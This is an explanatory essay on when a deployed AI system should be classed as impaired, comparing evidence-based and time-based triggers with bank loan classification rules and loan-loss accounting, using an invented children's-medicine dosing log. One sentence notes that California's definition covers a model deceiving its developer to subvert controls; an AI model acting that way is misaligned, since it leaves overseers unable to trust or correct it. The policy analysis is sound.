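# When to Class a Deployed AI System as Impaired: Evidence-Based and Time-Based Trigger Rules

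## What it means to class an AI system as impaired

A deployed AI system is one that people rely on outside the laboratory, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions, a driverless taxi, or an agent that runs commands on a company's servers. Such systems sometimes become unsafe after release, for example because an update introduces a fault or users make requests that nobody tested. The company that runs the system or a regulator then has to decide when to stop treating it as sound. A *trigger rule* sets out in advance which facts move a system into a worse class.

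To class an AI system as *impaired* is to declare it no longer safe to rely on as deployed, and to attach consequences such as limits on use, compulsory repair or withdrawal. The term comes from loan accounting, where a loan is impaired, roughly, once the lender no longer expects to collect all that the borrower owes. It is not an established status in AI law. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and finds the terms "serious incident" and "critical safety incident". These terms describe events rather than the condition of a system, so a company can have a serious incident while it remains undecided whether its system is still fit for use.

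The main choice in writing a trigger rule is whether to class a system as impaired as soon as there is good enough evidence of a fault, or only after incidents have recurred over a fixed period. Bank supervisors have long faced the same choice with bad loans, and they use both approaches. They class a loan as bad when it is ninety days overdue, or earlier if the borrower looks unlikely to repay.

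### Recording, reporting and reclassifying

It is easy to confuse reclassifying a system with two other acts that often come before it.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of incidents that editors compile from press reports and other open sources. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, instruct those editors to record allegations without ruling on every factual claim. A system counts as "implicated" if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it, which falls well short of proof that the system has a defect. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort the day's AI news into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and the OECD does not independently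 verify the articles' claims.

Reporting an incident to an authority does not change the system's class. Article 73 of the EU AI Act (2024), *Reporting of serious incidents*, will require providers of high-risk systems to report within a set number of days. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives the aims as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's template for such reports, with 29 criteria, and states that it offers no specific guidance on preventive or corrective action.

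Reclassifying an AI system changes what people may do with it. Someone with the power to restrict the system decides that it has moved from one class to another. That decision should not rest on the number of incident records alone. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how much harm the system does per use, and how much people use it (its *exposure*). If incidents double while use triples, there are more incidents on record even though the system has become safer per use.

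In their own case study, a search of the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it found two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations behind those records rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a single record can cover many conversations. A rule that counts records would therefore have shown a much smaller increase than a rule that counts harms.

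### Incident, hazard and near miss

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions, which are the most widely used. An *AI incident* is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is the same kind of event, except that it has not led to harm but "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards.

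Atherton and McGregor count "near harm" as an incident if something outside the system prevented the damage. It is a near harm when a worker cuts the power to a flailing robot, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because its safeguard worked as designed. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually only an "issue". The legal definitions are narrower. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm, as does most of California's definition of a "critical safety incident", although California's also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, even without actual harm.

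There is a case for using the narrow definition in reporting because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, a wider duty means more work for those who file reports and for the authorities who read them. It is harder to defend as a test of whether a system is sound, since a dangerous answer comes from the same fault whether or not a pharmacist is there to catch it.

### The two triggers

An *evidence-based trigger* reclassifies a system as impaired as soon as the evidence of a fault meets a stated standard, however little time has passed. Most of the argument is about what the standard should be. It could be one complaint, a complaint that a doctor has confirmed, or a fault that engineers can reproduce at will.

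A *time-based trigger* reclassifies a system as impaired only after a fault has lasted, or incidents have recurred, for a fixed period. Anyone can apply it by checking dates, and it leaves the company less room to argue that the evidence is still unclear.

A rule can combine evidence-based and time-based triggers. A *backstop* is a time limit at which reclassification becomes automatic if no evidence-based trigger has applied earlier. Many schemes have more than two classes. A *grade* is one class in a scheme ordered from best to worst, such as sound, under watch, impaired and withdrawn. (The OECD's reporting template also has a scale, from hazard to disaster, but it grades events, not systems.) To return to a better grade, a system must usually complete a *probation period*, which is a required length of time without faults.

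### One log under both triggers

Suppose a company runs an assistant that advises parents on children's medicines. On 1 March, an update makes it read weights in pounds as kilograms. For a toddler who weighs 22 pounds (10 kilograms), it calculates the dose for a 22-kilogram child, which is 2.2 times the correct dose. The invented log below lists only the bad answers that somebody noticed.

| Date of event | What followed the answer | Company learns of it | OECD term | AI Incident Database term |
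|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Pharmacist stops the parent | 12 March | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
| 24 March | Parent ignores the answer | 26 March | Hazard | Usually an issue |
| 15 April | Parent gives the dose; child spends a night in hospital | 20 April | Incident | Incident |
| 8 May | Pharmacist stops the parent | 11 May | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
| 30 May | Parent gives the dose; child falls ill and recovers at home | 2 June | Incident | Incident |

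In this example, the evidence-based trigger is met once a doctor has confirmed that an answer was dangerous and engineers have reproduced it on the deployed version. The company learns of the first bad answer on 12 March, but the doctor and engineers finish their work on 16 March, so the assistant is classed as impaired from 16 March.

Under the time-based trigger, the company classes the assistant as impaired once unsafe answers have recurred for 90 days with no gap of more than 30 days. The 90 days run from 3 March to 1 June, and no gap in the log is longer than 23 days. The company therefore classes the assistant as impaired on 1 June, 77 days later than under the evidence-based trigger. Between those two dates, parents received four more unsafe answers and two children came to harm.

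Small changes in the wording of either rule shift these dates considerably. *Detection delay*, in the last column, is the time from the start of the fault (1 March) to the reclassification.

| Rule | Day of reclassification | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based: doctor confirms, engineers reproduce | 16 March | 15 days |
| Evidence-based, but only after somebody has come to harm | 20 April at the earliest | 50 days |
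| Time-based, every unsafe answer counts | 1 June | 92 days |
| Time-based, only what the AI Incident Database calls an incident counts | 14 July at the earliest | 135 days |
| Time-based, only what the OECD calls an incident counts | 28 August at the earliest | 180 days |

The last two dates are so late because leaving out the milder events creates gaps of more than 30 days, and each of these gaps restarts the count. Both dates also depend on further bad answers after 30 May.

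The second row assumes that the parents told the company about the hospital stay, which is optimistic. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may see the dangerous output but not the harm, which happens outside its systems. If the parents had told only their doctor, a rule that requires confirmed harm might never have applied.

It can also be unclear whether the log holds five incidents or one, and Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem in the field. The OECD's phrase "series of events" would allow somebody to file the whole log as a single incident, and a trigger that requires repeated incidents would then not be met. Conversely, one incident can be counted as several, because the OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for about four days and later coverage is likely to enter as a separate event. Anyone who writes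 a time-based trigger has to define a recurrence before choosing the number of days.

If the engineers had failed to reproduce the error, perhaps because it appears only when parents phrase the weight in a certain way, the evidence-based trigger would not have applied in March. The same 90-day count, now serving as the backstop, would have required the company to class the assistant as impaired on 1 June. Suppose instead that the company had reclassified the assistant on 16 March and released a repair on 20 March. With a 90-day probation period, the assistant could return to a better grade on 18 June, provided no new unsafe answer turned up before then.

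### Three dates for one incident

Each log entry has the date of the event and an *awareness date*, when the responsible party learned of it. The date of reclassification applies to the system as a whole. The system gave its first bad answer on 3 March, and the responsible party learned of it on 12 March. Under the evidence-based trigger, the system is reclassified on 16 March.

The awareness date matters most for legal duties. Article 73 sets an outer limit of 15 days for reporting a serious incident after the provider or deployer "becomes aware" of it. If the night in hospital counts as serious harm to health, the company would have until 5 May, counting from 20 April, to report it to an authority. This reporting deadline does not determine how long a fault must last before the assistant counts as impaired.

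It also matters for time-based triggers. If the 90 days run from the day the company first learned of a bad answer, the assistant is classed as impaired on 10 June instead of 1 June, and a company can delay the classification by reading its complaints slowly. Better automatic monitoring would only partly solve this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

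Existing records are an unreliable basis for any such count. The OECD's template has only one date field, the date of first known occurrence, and it is not one of the seven mandatory fields. The European Commission's template includes start, end and detection dates but, as Sidhu and colleagues observe, does not define them, so "end" could mean the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped. Editors at the AI Incident Database prefer the date of the event, then the date of the earliest harm, then a filing or first-report date, and use the publication date as a last resort. As a result, two entries there can appear a month apart because one uses the date of a lawsuit.

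### Late classification and false classification

A trigger rule fails if it classes a faulty system as impaired too late or classes a sound system as impaired. The second failure is called a *false classification*.

Evidence-based triggers produce false classifications when the standard of evidence is low. Suppose the parent in the first entry had typed 22 kilograms by mistake and the assistant had answered correctly for that weight. The pharmacist could not have told the two cases apart. A rule that applies on a single complaint would have classed a working assistant as impaired on 12 March. Requiring the fault to be reproduced prevents this error but adds a delay of four days.

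A time-based trigger is often the cautious choice in this respect, but even one with a long period can class a sound system as impaired if the system is very widely used. Suppose a sound assistant gives one dangerous answer in every 200,000 conversations. At 10,000 conversations a day, it would give one every 20 days on average, slightly more often than in the invented log, so the 90-day rule could well apply to it. At 1,000 conversations a day, it would give one every 200 days, and the rule would almost certainly not apply. Gomez and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which low-level harm across a huge population never stops. A trigger that responds to any harm is then meaningless because it is always on. They propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm, which requires some estimate of exposure.

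Late and false classifications harm different people. In the log, late classification harmed the children who took the wrong dose in April and May, while the company loses money later, if at all, through lawsuits or fines. A false classification immediately loses the company revenue and engineering time. It also deprives parents of a sound source of advice at two in the morning, when the alternative may be a guess. The company usually keeps the log, runs the tests and decides what they prove, yet a false classification hurts it at once, while most of the harm from a late one falls on other people. This is a reason not to leave the standard of evidence entirely to the company, and to add a backstop that applies even when the company finds the evidence inconclusive.

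## Bank loans: ninety days overdue or unlikely to be repaid

A bank is in much the same position as the company in the medicine example. It keeps the records on its own loans, makes the first judgement on whether a loan has gone bad, and loses money when it admits that one has. Supervisors have responded with a trigger rule that combines evidence about the borrower with a limit on how many days a payment can be overdue.

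The international version comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets standards for large international banks. Its *Problem assets* (2026) defines a *non-performing exposure*, roughly a bad loan. The Committee first published the definition in 2017. During the financial crisis, banks had sorted their loans by different and often undisclosed methods, so supervisors struggled to compare bad loans across banks.

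Putting a loan in this class costs the bank money. Expected-loss accounting already requires banks to set money aside for sound loans, but a bad loan usually requires more, and often more capital. The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes common rules for bank supervisors in the EU. According to the EBA's *Risk Dashboard* (2026), banks in the EU and the wider European Economic Area held €376.8 billion of non-performing loans in March 2026, or 1.8% of their lending.

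### How a loan becomes non-performing

The definition first takes in every loan that the bank already treats as "defaulted" under the capital rules or as "credit-impaired" in its accounts. It then adds two tests for the remaining loans:

- A material loan is more than 90 days overdue.
- There is evidence that the borrower is unlikely to repay in full unless the bank sells the collateral (the house or other asset that secures the loan).

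The evidence test applies "regardless of the number of days the exposure is past due", so a loan can be non-performing before the borrower has missed a payment. The rule is therefore an evidence-based trigger with a 90-day backstop.

Suppose a bakery makes a loan payment to its bank on the first of each month. On 10 January, a supermarket that buys most of its bread cancels the contract. If the bank's analysts check the accounts and conclude that the bakery will run out of cash by March, the bank must class the loan as non-performing in January. If nobody checks, the bank classes the loan as non-performing at the end of May, when the missed 1 March payment is ninety days overdue and about 140 days have passed since the bakery lost the contract.

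The Basel Committee lists kinds of evidence that a bank can use, including the borrower's past payment behaviour, new facts about the borrower's situation, and financial measures such as a company's debt relative to its earnings or a consumer's credit score. It does not say how bad any of these measures must be for a loan to count as unlikely to be repaid. Two competent analysts could disagree about the same borrower's accounts, and an analyst who works for the bank has a reason to be optimistic.

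Bonds and similar securities have an additional step. If an issuer has missed all or part of a payment for more than 30 days, the bank must assess the issuer's finances, and the result determines the class. The time limit only triggers an assessment, but this addresses the most common reason evidence-based triggers fail, which is that nobody has gathered the evidence.

Collateral does not stop a loan from being classed as non-performing. A mortgage is non-performing once the borrower is 90 days behind, even if the house is worth twice the debt. The classification describes whether the borrower is paying as agreed, and the bank estimates its likely loss separately.

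#### Small arrears

National supervisors set a materiality threshold so that a forgotten fee does not cause a sound loan to be classed as bad. In the EU, the threshold has a fixed part and a relative part. The fixed part is at most €100 for consumers and small businesses and €500 for other borrowers. The relative part is normally 1% of everything the borrower owes the bank.

Arrears count only if they exceed both parts of the threshold. If someone who owes €40,000 misses a payment of €300, the arrears are above the €100 limit but below the percentage limit, because they are only 0.75% of the debt. After a second missed payment, the arrears are €600, or 1.5% of the debt, and exceed both limits.

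The threshold also affects when the 90 days begin. The Basel Committee treats a loan as overdue from the first missed payment, even if the sum is too small to be material. Under EU rules, the arrears must stay above both limits for more than 90 days in a row. The borrower in this example therefore gets an extra month under EU rules, although both rules use a 90-day period.

#### The borrower's other loans

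A bank that classes one material loan to a company as non-performing should class all its other loans to that company the same way, because a company that cannot pay one debt is unlikely to pay the rest. Banks may judge consumer loans one at a time, though they should still take the borrower's other loans into account. If the company belongs to a group, loans to its sister companies do not automatically count as non-performing, but the bank has to consider the bad loan when it assesses those companies.

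Countries differ on whether a borrower's overdue loans make the borrower's other loans non-performing too. *The identification and measurement of non-performing assets* (Baudino, Orlandi and Zamil, 2018) compares the rules in Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, the euro area and the United States. In the euro area, all of a borrower's loans become non-performing once 20% of them by value are at least 90 days overdue. In the United States, a bank must review the borrower's other loans but need not reclassify them.

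The same question arises when several AI products run on one model. A fault in the medicine assistant may come from its own update or from the shared model, and there is reason to suspect another company's product only if the fault comes from the model. The American approach of reviewing related cases fits better here than automatic reclassification.

### Forbearance

*Forbearance* is a concession that a bank grants only because a borrower is in financial difficulty. The bank might extend the loan, lower the interest rate or allow some months without payments. This can be sensible for both sides, since a bakery that survives may repay more than one that closes.

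A bank can also use forbearance to avoid the ninety-day trigger. If the bank moves the March payment to September, nothing is overdue in May. The Basel Committee therefore requires the bank to class the loan as non-performing if it would have had to do so without the concession, even if the bank has written an entirely new contract. A concession on a loan that is already non-performing does not change its class.

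The EU has turned part of this judgement into arithmetic. When a bank grants forbearance, it calculates the present value of the payments it expected before the change and of those it expects afterwards. It discounts both at the loan's original interest rate:

Loss = (value of old payments − value of new payments) ÷ value of old payments

If the loss is more than 1%, the bank must class the borrower as being in default, which also makes the loan non-performing.

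A bank lends €100,000 at 4%, with interest due once a year. If it waives one year's interest, it gives up €4,000 due in twelve months, which is worth €4,000 ÷ 1.04 = €3,846 today. The loss is about 3.8% of the loan, so the borrower is in default. If the bank instead delays the €4,000 by a year and charges 4% interest on it, the present value stays the same. The borrower then passes the arithmetic test, but the bank still has to look for other signs of trouble.

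#### The dispute over the 1% limit

In 2024, EU legislators told the EBA to review these rules and consider the need for flexibility. One option was to raise the limit to 5%. The argument for this is that a strict limit can discourage concessions that would save the borrower. A bank may refuse a concession if it expects its costs to rise as soon as it grants one. The default may also appear in a public credit register, which may lead other lenders to turn the borrower away, and a temporary cash shortage can then end in insolvency.

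The EBA's *Guidelines on amending Guidelines on the application of the definition of default* (2026), which apply from 19 October 2026, keep the limit at 1%. The EBA argues that a higher limit would encourage banks to grant a series of small concessions, each just below the limit, without restoring the borrower's finances. It says banks can already help with short-term problems, for example by granting a payment holiday if the borrower repays the missed amounts in full within three months. It also notes that a bank's capital is often only about 5% of its total exposure, so losses of 1% to 5% on a large part of its loans could use up much of that capital.

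These arguments are reasonable, and the one about repeated small concessions is especially relevant to India, as the end of this section shows. The EBA's claim that the 1% limit produces no false classifications is weaker, because it is true almost by definition. The EBA counts every loss above 1% as a genuine default, even if nearly all of those borrowers later recover.

### Leaving the class always takes time

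A bank can class a loan as non-performing on the day it learns of a bankruptcy. It cannot move the loan back on the day it hears good news. The Basel Committee requires all of the following at once:

- The borrower has no material debt more than 90 days overdue.
- The borrower has made every payment on time for a continuous period, which the supervisor sets at three months or more.
- The borrower's situation has improved enough to make full repayment likely.
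- The loan no longer counts as defaulted under the capital rules or impaired in the accounts.

If the bakery finds a bigger customer in June, the bank has strong evidence of recovery but must still wait for the payments. As a narrow exception, supervisors can agree in advance to a shorter period if the bank is restructuring the borrower's business and takes a direct part in it.

The Committee also bars banks from treating the rest of a loan as sound just because they have written off the part that looks hopeless. If a bank repossesses the collateral, the loan stays in the class until the bank has sold the collateral and received the money.

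A loan with forbearance has a second, longer probation period, which can overlap with the first. The loan stays "forborne" until the borrower has paid on time for at least a year and is out of financial difficulty. If the bakery's new payment schedule starts on 1 July, the loan could leave the non-performing class at the beginning of October, but it would remain forborne until the following July. If the bank granted another concession in April, the year would start again.

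The EU is stricter. A non-performing loan with forbearance stays classed as non-performing for at least a year, and the borrower then remains on probation. During probation, the loan becomes non-performing again if the borrower falls 30 days behind, rather than the usual 90, or receives a second concession, according to a 2019 EBA report on bad loans. A past fault therefore reduces the evidence needed to reclassify the loan, which seems right because a borrower who has recently been in trouble is more likely to be in trouble again.

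Leaving the class takes longer than entering it because recovery takes longer to establish. A single event, such as the loss of the supermarket contract, can show that a loan has gone bad, but the main evidence of recovery is payments made on time, which come only once a month. The bank also gains from an early exit, so a fixed period limits the effect of its optimism.

The drawback is that some borrowers keep a bad label after they have recovered. In its 2026 review, the EBA considered cutting the one-year period to between three and six months for borrowers with smaller concessions. It decided against this because a separate EU law requires a year before such loans can stop being classed as non-performing. This legal reason doesn't settle whether a year is the right length.

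Practice elsewhere varies widely. Baudino and colleagues found that some countries let banks stop classing a loan as non-performing as soon as the arrears fall below three months, while others first require six months to a year of continued repayment. A small minority allowed a bank to remove the classification immediately by restructuring the loan.

A probation period works for loans because every due date tests the borrower again. An AI system that its owner has switched off produces no dangerous answers, so ninety days without one are not evidence that the system has been fixed. A probation rule for AI systems would have to require a minimum amount of supervised use or testing during the period.

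### The case for a day count, and the case against it

Anyone with the contract and the payment records can count the days a loan is overdue. To judge whether a company will repay, an analyst needs its accounts and a view of its industry, and the work takes several hours. A bank with a million credit-card customers cannot review each one this way, and Baudino and colleagues found that the vast majority of countries rely on the day count for consumer loans.

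A day count also makes banks easier to compare, which was one of the Basel Committee's main aims. The older definition of default allowed supervisors to use 180 days instead of 90 for consumer and public-sector loans, so a bank in a country that used 180 days could look healthier than a bank elsewhere with identical customers. The newer definition uses 90 days for everyone.

The Committee based its definition on what many countries' rules already had in common, and there is no sign that anyone calculated 90 days as the best compromise between late and false classifications. The number is useful mainly because everyone uses it. It would be a mistake to apply it to AI systems as though it were a finding about how long it takes to confirm a fault.

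The most obvious objection to the day count is that a missed payment is a late sign of trouble. In the bakery example, the bank could have known in January what it learned from the count in May. Baudino and colleagues were surprised to find that a sizeable minority of countries relied mainly on the day count even for business loans. They accept this for small loans but consider it more problematic for large and complex ones, where a closer look at the borrower is worth the effort.

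#### When the count condemns sound borrowers

A day count can also misclassify debts. In factoring, a business sells its unpaid invoices to a bank, which pays the business at once and later collects from the business's customers. These customers are often large companies that take weeks to check an invoice, and they may not know that a bank now owns it.

Suppose a company receives one invoice a week and pays each of them 35 days late. About five invoices are overdue at any moment, though none is ever more than 35 days late. A bank that counts how long the company as a whole has had something overdue will reach 90 days and class a solvent customer as being in default. This is the same error as with the sound assistant that holds 10,000 conversations a day.

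EU rules already had an exception for companies with no invoice more than 30 days overdue, but that would not help the company in the example. The EBA found that companies with good credit ratings in several countries had paid at least one invoice more than 30 days late. It also found that, on average, 98% of customers classed as in default in this business between 2021 and 2023 returned to a sound class or paid in full. The new guidelines therefore raise the exception's limit from 30 to 90 days for each invoice.

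The EBA refused to extend the exception to leasing. A leasing company has a direct contract with its customer and can chase late payments itself, so it has less excuse for not knowing why they are late.

The EBA accepted a high recovery rate as evidence of false classification for invoices but not for restructured loans. These positions are compatible because a bank has lost money on a restructured loan but usually loses nothing on a late invoice. They show, however, that nobody can count false classifications without first defining the class. An AI system that engineers repair within a week was correctly classed as impaired if "impaired" means unsafe to rely on today, but wrongly classed if it means having a lasting defect.

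#### How much the evidence test catches

It would be useful to know what share of bad loans the evidence test identifies before the day count does. EU banks report something close to this in a separate EBA category for non-performing loans that are unlikely to be repaid but no more than 90 days overdue.

However, this category describes the loans on the books on a particular day, so it does not measure early detection. If a bank classes a loan on evidence in January and the borrower is 100 days behind by June, the loan has left the category even though it met the evidence test first. A loan first classed on the day count can also enter the category if the borrower has caught up but the probation period has not ended. To measure early detection, banks would have to record and keep which test each loan met first.

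The EBA's figures give an idea of how much the fixed rules add. In December 2014, 6.5% of loans at EU banks were non-performing, but only 6.3% were defaulted and 6.0% were impaired in the accounts. The gap between non-performing and impaired loans was about 8% of non-performing loans. The EBA attributes the gaps mainly to automatic rules in its definition of a non-performing loan, such as the strict 90-day limit, the one-year wait before a loan can leave the category, and the extension of non-performing status to a borrower's other loans. By June 2019, the three measures were within 0.2 percentage points of one another, partly because supervisors had pushed banks to use the stricter definition in their own work.

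### Grades by condition and grades by days

Many supervisors use more than two classes. Ten of the eleven Asian jurisdictions that Baudino and colleagues surveyed required banks to grade their loans, most often on a five-grade scale. Latin American and Caribbean countries used between five and sixteen grades.

The United States and India use almost the same names for their loan grades. American supervisors define the grades by the loan's condition, while the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank and bank supervisor, defines them mostly by the number of days and months that have passed.

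| Grade | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Special mention | A potential weakness that deserves management's close attention | Overdue by up to 30 days (SMA-0), 31 to 60 days (SMA-1) or 61 to 90 days (SMA-2) |
| Substandard | A well-defined weakness that puts repayment at risk | Non-performing for up to 12 months |
| Doubtful | Weaknesses that make full repayment highly questionable and improbable | In the substandard grade for 12 months |
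| Loss | Uncollectible, or worth so little that the bank should not keep it on its books | Identified as uncollectible by the bank, its auditors or the Reserve Bank's inspectors |

Under the American definitions, the bakery's loan would probably become substandard in January, when the bakery lost its main customer. Baudino and colleagues confirm that supervisors can put a loan in this grade while the borrower is still paying as agreed. On the Indian scale, the loan would stay in the top grade until March. It would then pass through the three special mention accounts, become substandard at the end of May and doubtful a year later.

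The Indian special mention accounts give the bank and the supervisor three warnings before a loan becomes non-performing, and nobody has to argue about whether a weakness is "potential" or "well-defined". But the warnings come only after the borrower has missed a payment. The American special mention grade can apply earlier, if someone examines the loan and is willing to write down what they find.

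Both schemes combine time-based and evidence-based rules. American supervisors use day counts for consumer loans, which become substandard at 90 days overdue and a loss at 120 or 180 days, depending on the type of credit. The Indian rules allow a bank to skip the waiting time if the collateral has lost much of its value. A loan can go straight to doubtful if the collateral is worth less than half of its last assessed value, and should go straight to loss if the collateral would cover less than a tenth of the debt.

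The consequences of a grade also differ. In most of the Asian countries in the survey, the substandard, doubtful and loss grades together make up the non-performing class. In the United States, loans with these grades are "adversely classified", a broader category with no official link to a non-performing class. American banks generally stop recording interest as income when a loan is 90 days overdue, but they can continue if the loan is well secured and they are in the process of collecting it. Good collateral can therefore soften the treatment of an overdue loan in the United States, but not under the Basel Committee's definition.

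### India's asset quality review

In the 2000s, Indian banks lent heavily for power stations, roads and steelworks. Many of these projects ran late or earned less than expected. By the early 2010s, the borrowers were struggling, but the banks reported relatively few bad loans.

One reason was that the supervisor itself, the Reserve Bank, allowed banks from 2008 to restructure many troubled loans and keep them in the standard grade, the grade for sound loans. If a power station was running late, a bank could give it more years to pay, and days overdue would then be counted from the new due dates. The Reserve Bank ended this treatment for most new restructurings in April 2015.

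Another reason was *evergreening*, in which a bank lends a borrower new money to pay off its existing debt. Suppose a steelworks owes 100 million rupees at 3% interest per quarter and earns nothing. Just before each quarter's interest is 90 days overdue, the bank lends the company enough to pay it. After three years the debt has grown to about 143 million rupees, but the loan has never been more than 90 days overdue, because the count of overdue days doesn't depend on where the payments came from.

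To avoid relying on the banks' own grades, the Reserve Bank began in 2014 to collect data on large borrowers from all banks in a single register. Inspectors could then check whether one bank classed a company as sound while another classed it as troubled. Between August and November 2015, they used this information in the *asset quality review*, a special inspection of 36 banks, including all the state-owned ones.

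Raghuram Rajan, governor of the Reserve Bank at the time, later described the problem in a 2018 note to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that banks had set aside too little for loans that had been bad for a long time. They also did not follow uniform procedures, he wrote, and a loan that was non-performing at one bank appeared as performing at others. This inconsistency undermines the main argument for a day count, which is that different people will reach the same answer from the same dates. Each bank had different dates because each had made its own concessions and new loans to the borrower.

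The Reserve Bank told the banks to correct the grades over the following two quarters. Its *Financial Stability Report* of June 2016 gives the results as shares of all bank lending:

| | September 2015 | March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-performing loans | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| Restructured loans still graded standard | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| Both together | 11.3% | 11.5% |

Reported bad loans rose by half in six months, while the total of bad and restructured loans hardly moved. Banks had reclassified loans from sound to bad, though the borrowers' condition had not suddenly worsened. The Reserve Bank attributed most of the increase to this reclassification.

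Non-performing loans continued to rise, to 9.6% of lending in March 2017 and 11.6% in March 2018. The cause of this later increase is less clear. The first inspection probably missed some loans that were already bad in 2015, while others failed afterwards. In February 2018, the Reserve Bank also withdrew its remaining restructuring schemes, which forced banks to reclassify more loans.

Later inspections suggest that a single review did not end the problem. Yes Bank, a private bank, reported about 7.5 billion rupees of non-performing loans for March 2016. Inspectors who examined the same books put the figure at about 49 billion. From 2017, the Reserve Bank required banks to publish large differences of this kind so that investors could see how far a bank's own grades differed from the inspectors'.

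The Basel Committee's current rules on forbearance address much of what went wrong. Evergreening, in which a bank lends a borrower the money to repay an old loan, remains harder to catch because the new loan looks like ordinary business unless somebody asks what the borrower did with the money. An AI company could do the equivalent by releasing a new version that still has the fault and counting the days without incidents from the release date. A trigger rule can prevent this by treating the new version as the same system until somebody has shown that the repair works.

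The delay also made the correction more painful, because a bank has to cover a recognised loss from its profits or capital, and Indian banks had to recognise several years of losses within a short time. Chopra, Subramanian and Tantri (2021) emphasise in *Bank Cleanups, Capitalization, and Lending* that the review came without a matching plan to give the banks new capital. Banks short of capital have less to lend to healthy companies and a new reason to hide further bad loans.

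## Loan-loss accounting: incurred losses and expected losses

Supervisors determine when a bank must class a loan as non-performing, while accounting standards determine when it must subtract the likely loss from its profits. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose standards apply in the EU and many other countries, has used two triggers. Under its older standard, IAS 39, a bank recorded a loss only if it had evidence that something had already gone wrong. Under the successor, IFRS 9, a bank sets aside some money for every loan from the start, and more once the risk of default has risen significantly.

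Accountants call this money a *loss allowance*. Every increase in it lowers the bank's profit for that period.

### IAS 39 and the loss event

The standard's text, in the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 39*, sets two conditions for treating a loan as impaired. The bank needs objective evidence of a *loss event* that happened after it made the loan, and it must be able to estimate reliably how the event will affect future payments. Loss events include:

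- serious financial difficulty of the borrower
- a missed payment or other breach of contract
- a concession that the bank would not otherwise have considered
- a probable bankruptcy
- data pointing to lower repayments across a whole group of loans, such as more late payments or higher local unemployment

Under the incurred-loss model, a bank could not record losses that it expected from future events, "no matter how likely" they were. A downgrade of the borrower's credit rating was not enough on its own to justify recording a loss. IAS Plus' *Financial instruments — Impairment* explains that banks had to assume borrowers would repay every loan until evidence to the contrary appeared.

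IAS 39 therefore had an evidence-based trigger with no waiting period, but it became known as slow. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies called for a more forward-looking model. The European Commission cites that call, and concerns from the crisis, as reasons for the new standard, which the IASB published in July 2014. The main change, according to an answer to a question in the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2017), is that a bank no longer has to wait for a "credit event" before it recognises a loss. The new standard applies in the EU to financial years beginning in 2018 or later.

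The criticism of IAS 39 needs qualifying, because banks did not always have to wait for a particular borrower to miss a payment before recognising a loss. According to IAS Plus' *Impairment*, the committee that interprets the standards confirmed in 2004 that banks should recognise losses that had already occurred in a group of loans but were not yet apparent. Suppose a bank knows from experience that 50 of its mortgage customers lose their jobs each month and stop paying about two months later. At any moment, roughly 100 customers have lost their jobs but are still paying, and the bank could make an allowance for them without knowing who they were. It could not make an allowance for job cuts next spring, even if everyone expected them.

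An evidence-based rule can thus be slow if it accepts only proof of harm already done. For the medicine assistant, requiring confirmed harm added five weeks.

### The three stages of IFRS 9

IFRS 9 sorts loans into three stages. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016) sets out how large the allowance must be and how the bank calculates interest income.

| Stage | Condition of the loan | Defaults that the allowance covers | Interest income calculated on |
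|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No significant increase in credit risk since the bank made the loan | Those possible in the next 12 months | The full loan |
| 2 | Significant increase in credit risk | Those possible over the loan's remaining life | The full loan |
| 3 | Credit-impaired, for example in default | Those possible over the loan's remaining life | The loan minus the allowance |

In its simplest form, the expected loss is a product of three estimates:

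Expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed

The bank has to consider several possible outcomes and weight them by probability. It can no longer ignore a likely event just because it has not happened yet.

The trigger for Stage 2 is a change in the risk of default since the bank made the loan. In one IFRS Foundation example, a bank lends to a company whose debts are already risky, and sales then fall at three of the company's five main subsidiaries. The loan stays in Stage 1 because the bank had expected a downturn in the industry and the company's restructuring will make its debts easier to refinance. In another example, a property company's loan moves to Stage 2 because the company's cash flow has weakened, even though the property might cover nearly all of the debt.

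A purely relative test would also flag a very safe borrower whose risk had risen from 0.01% to 0.03%. To avoid this, a bank may assume that the risk has not increased significantly if it is still low in absolute terms.

The relative test would work badly as the only test for an AI system. A company could release an assistant with a known dangerous fault, and the assistant would stay in the best grade as long as it got no worse. A rule for AI systems also needs a fixed limit on how unsafe a system may be.

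Stage 2 has no probation period. If the increase in risk is no longer significant at the next reporting date, the bank returns the loan to Stage 1. This rule is much more lenient than the supervisory rules for leaving the non-performing class, but Stage 2 is an early warning that changes the allowance and does not restrict the borrower. Letting an AI system leave a class this easily would be riskier if the class were the only thing preventing its use on patients.

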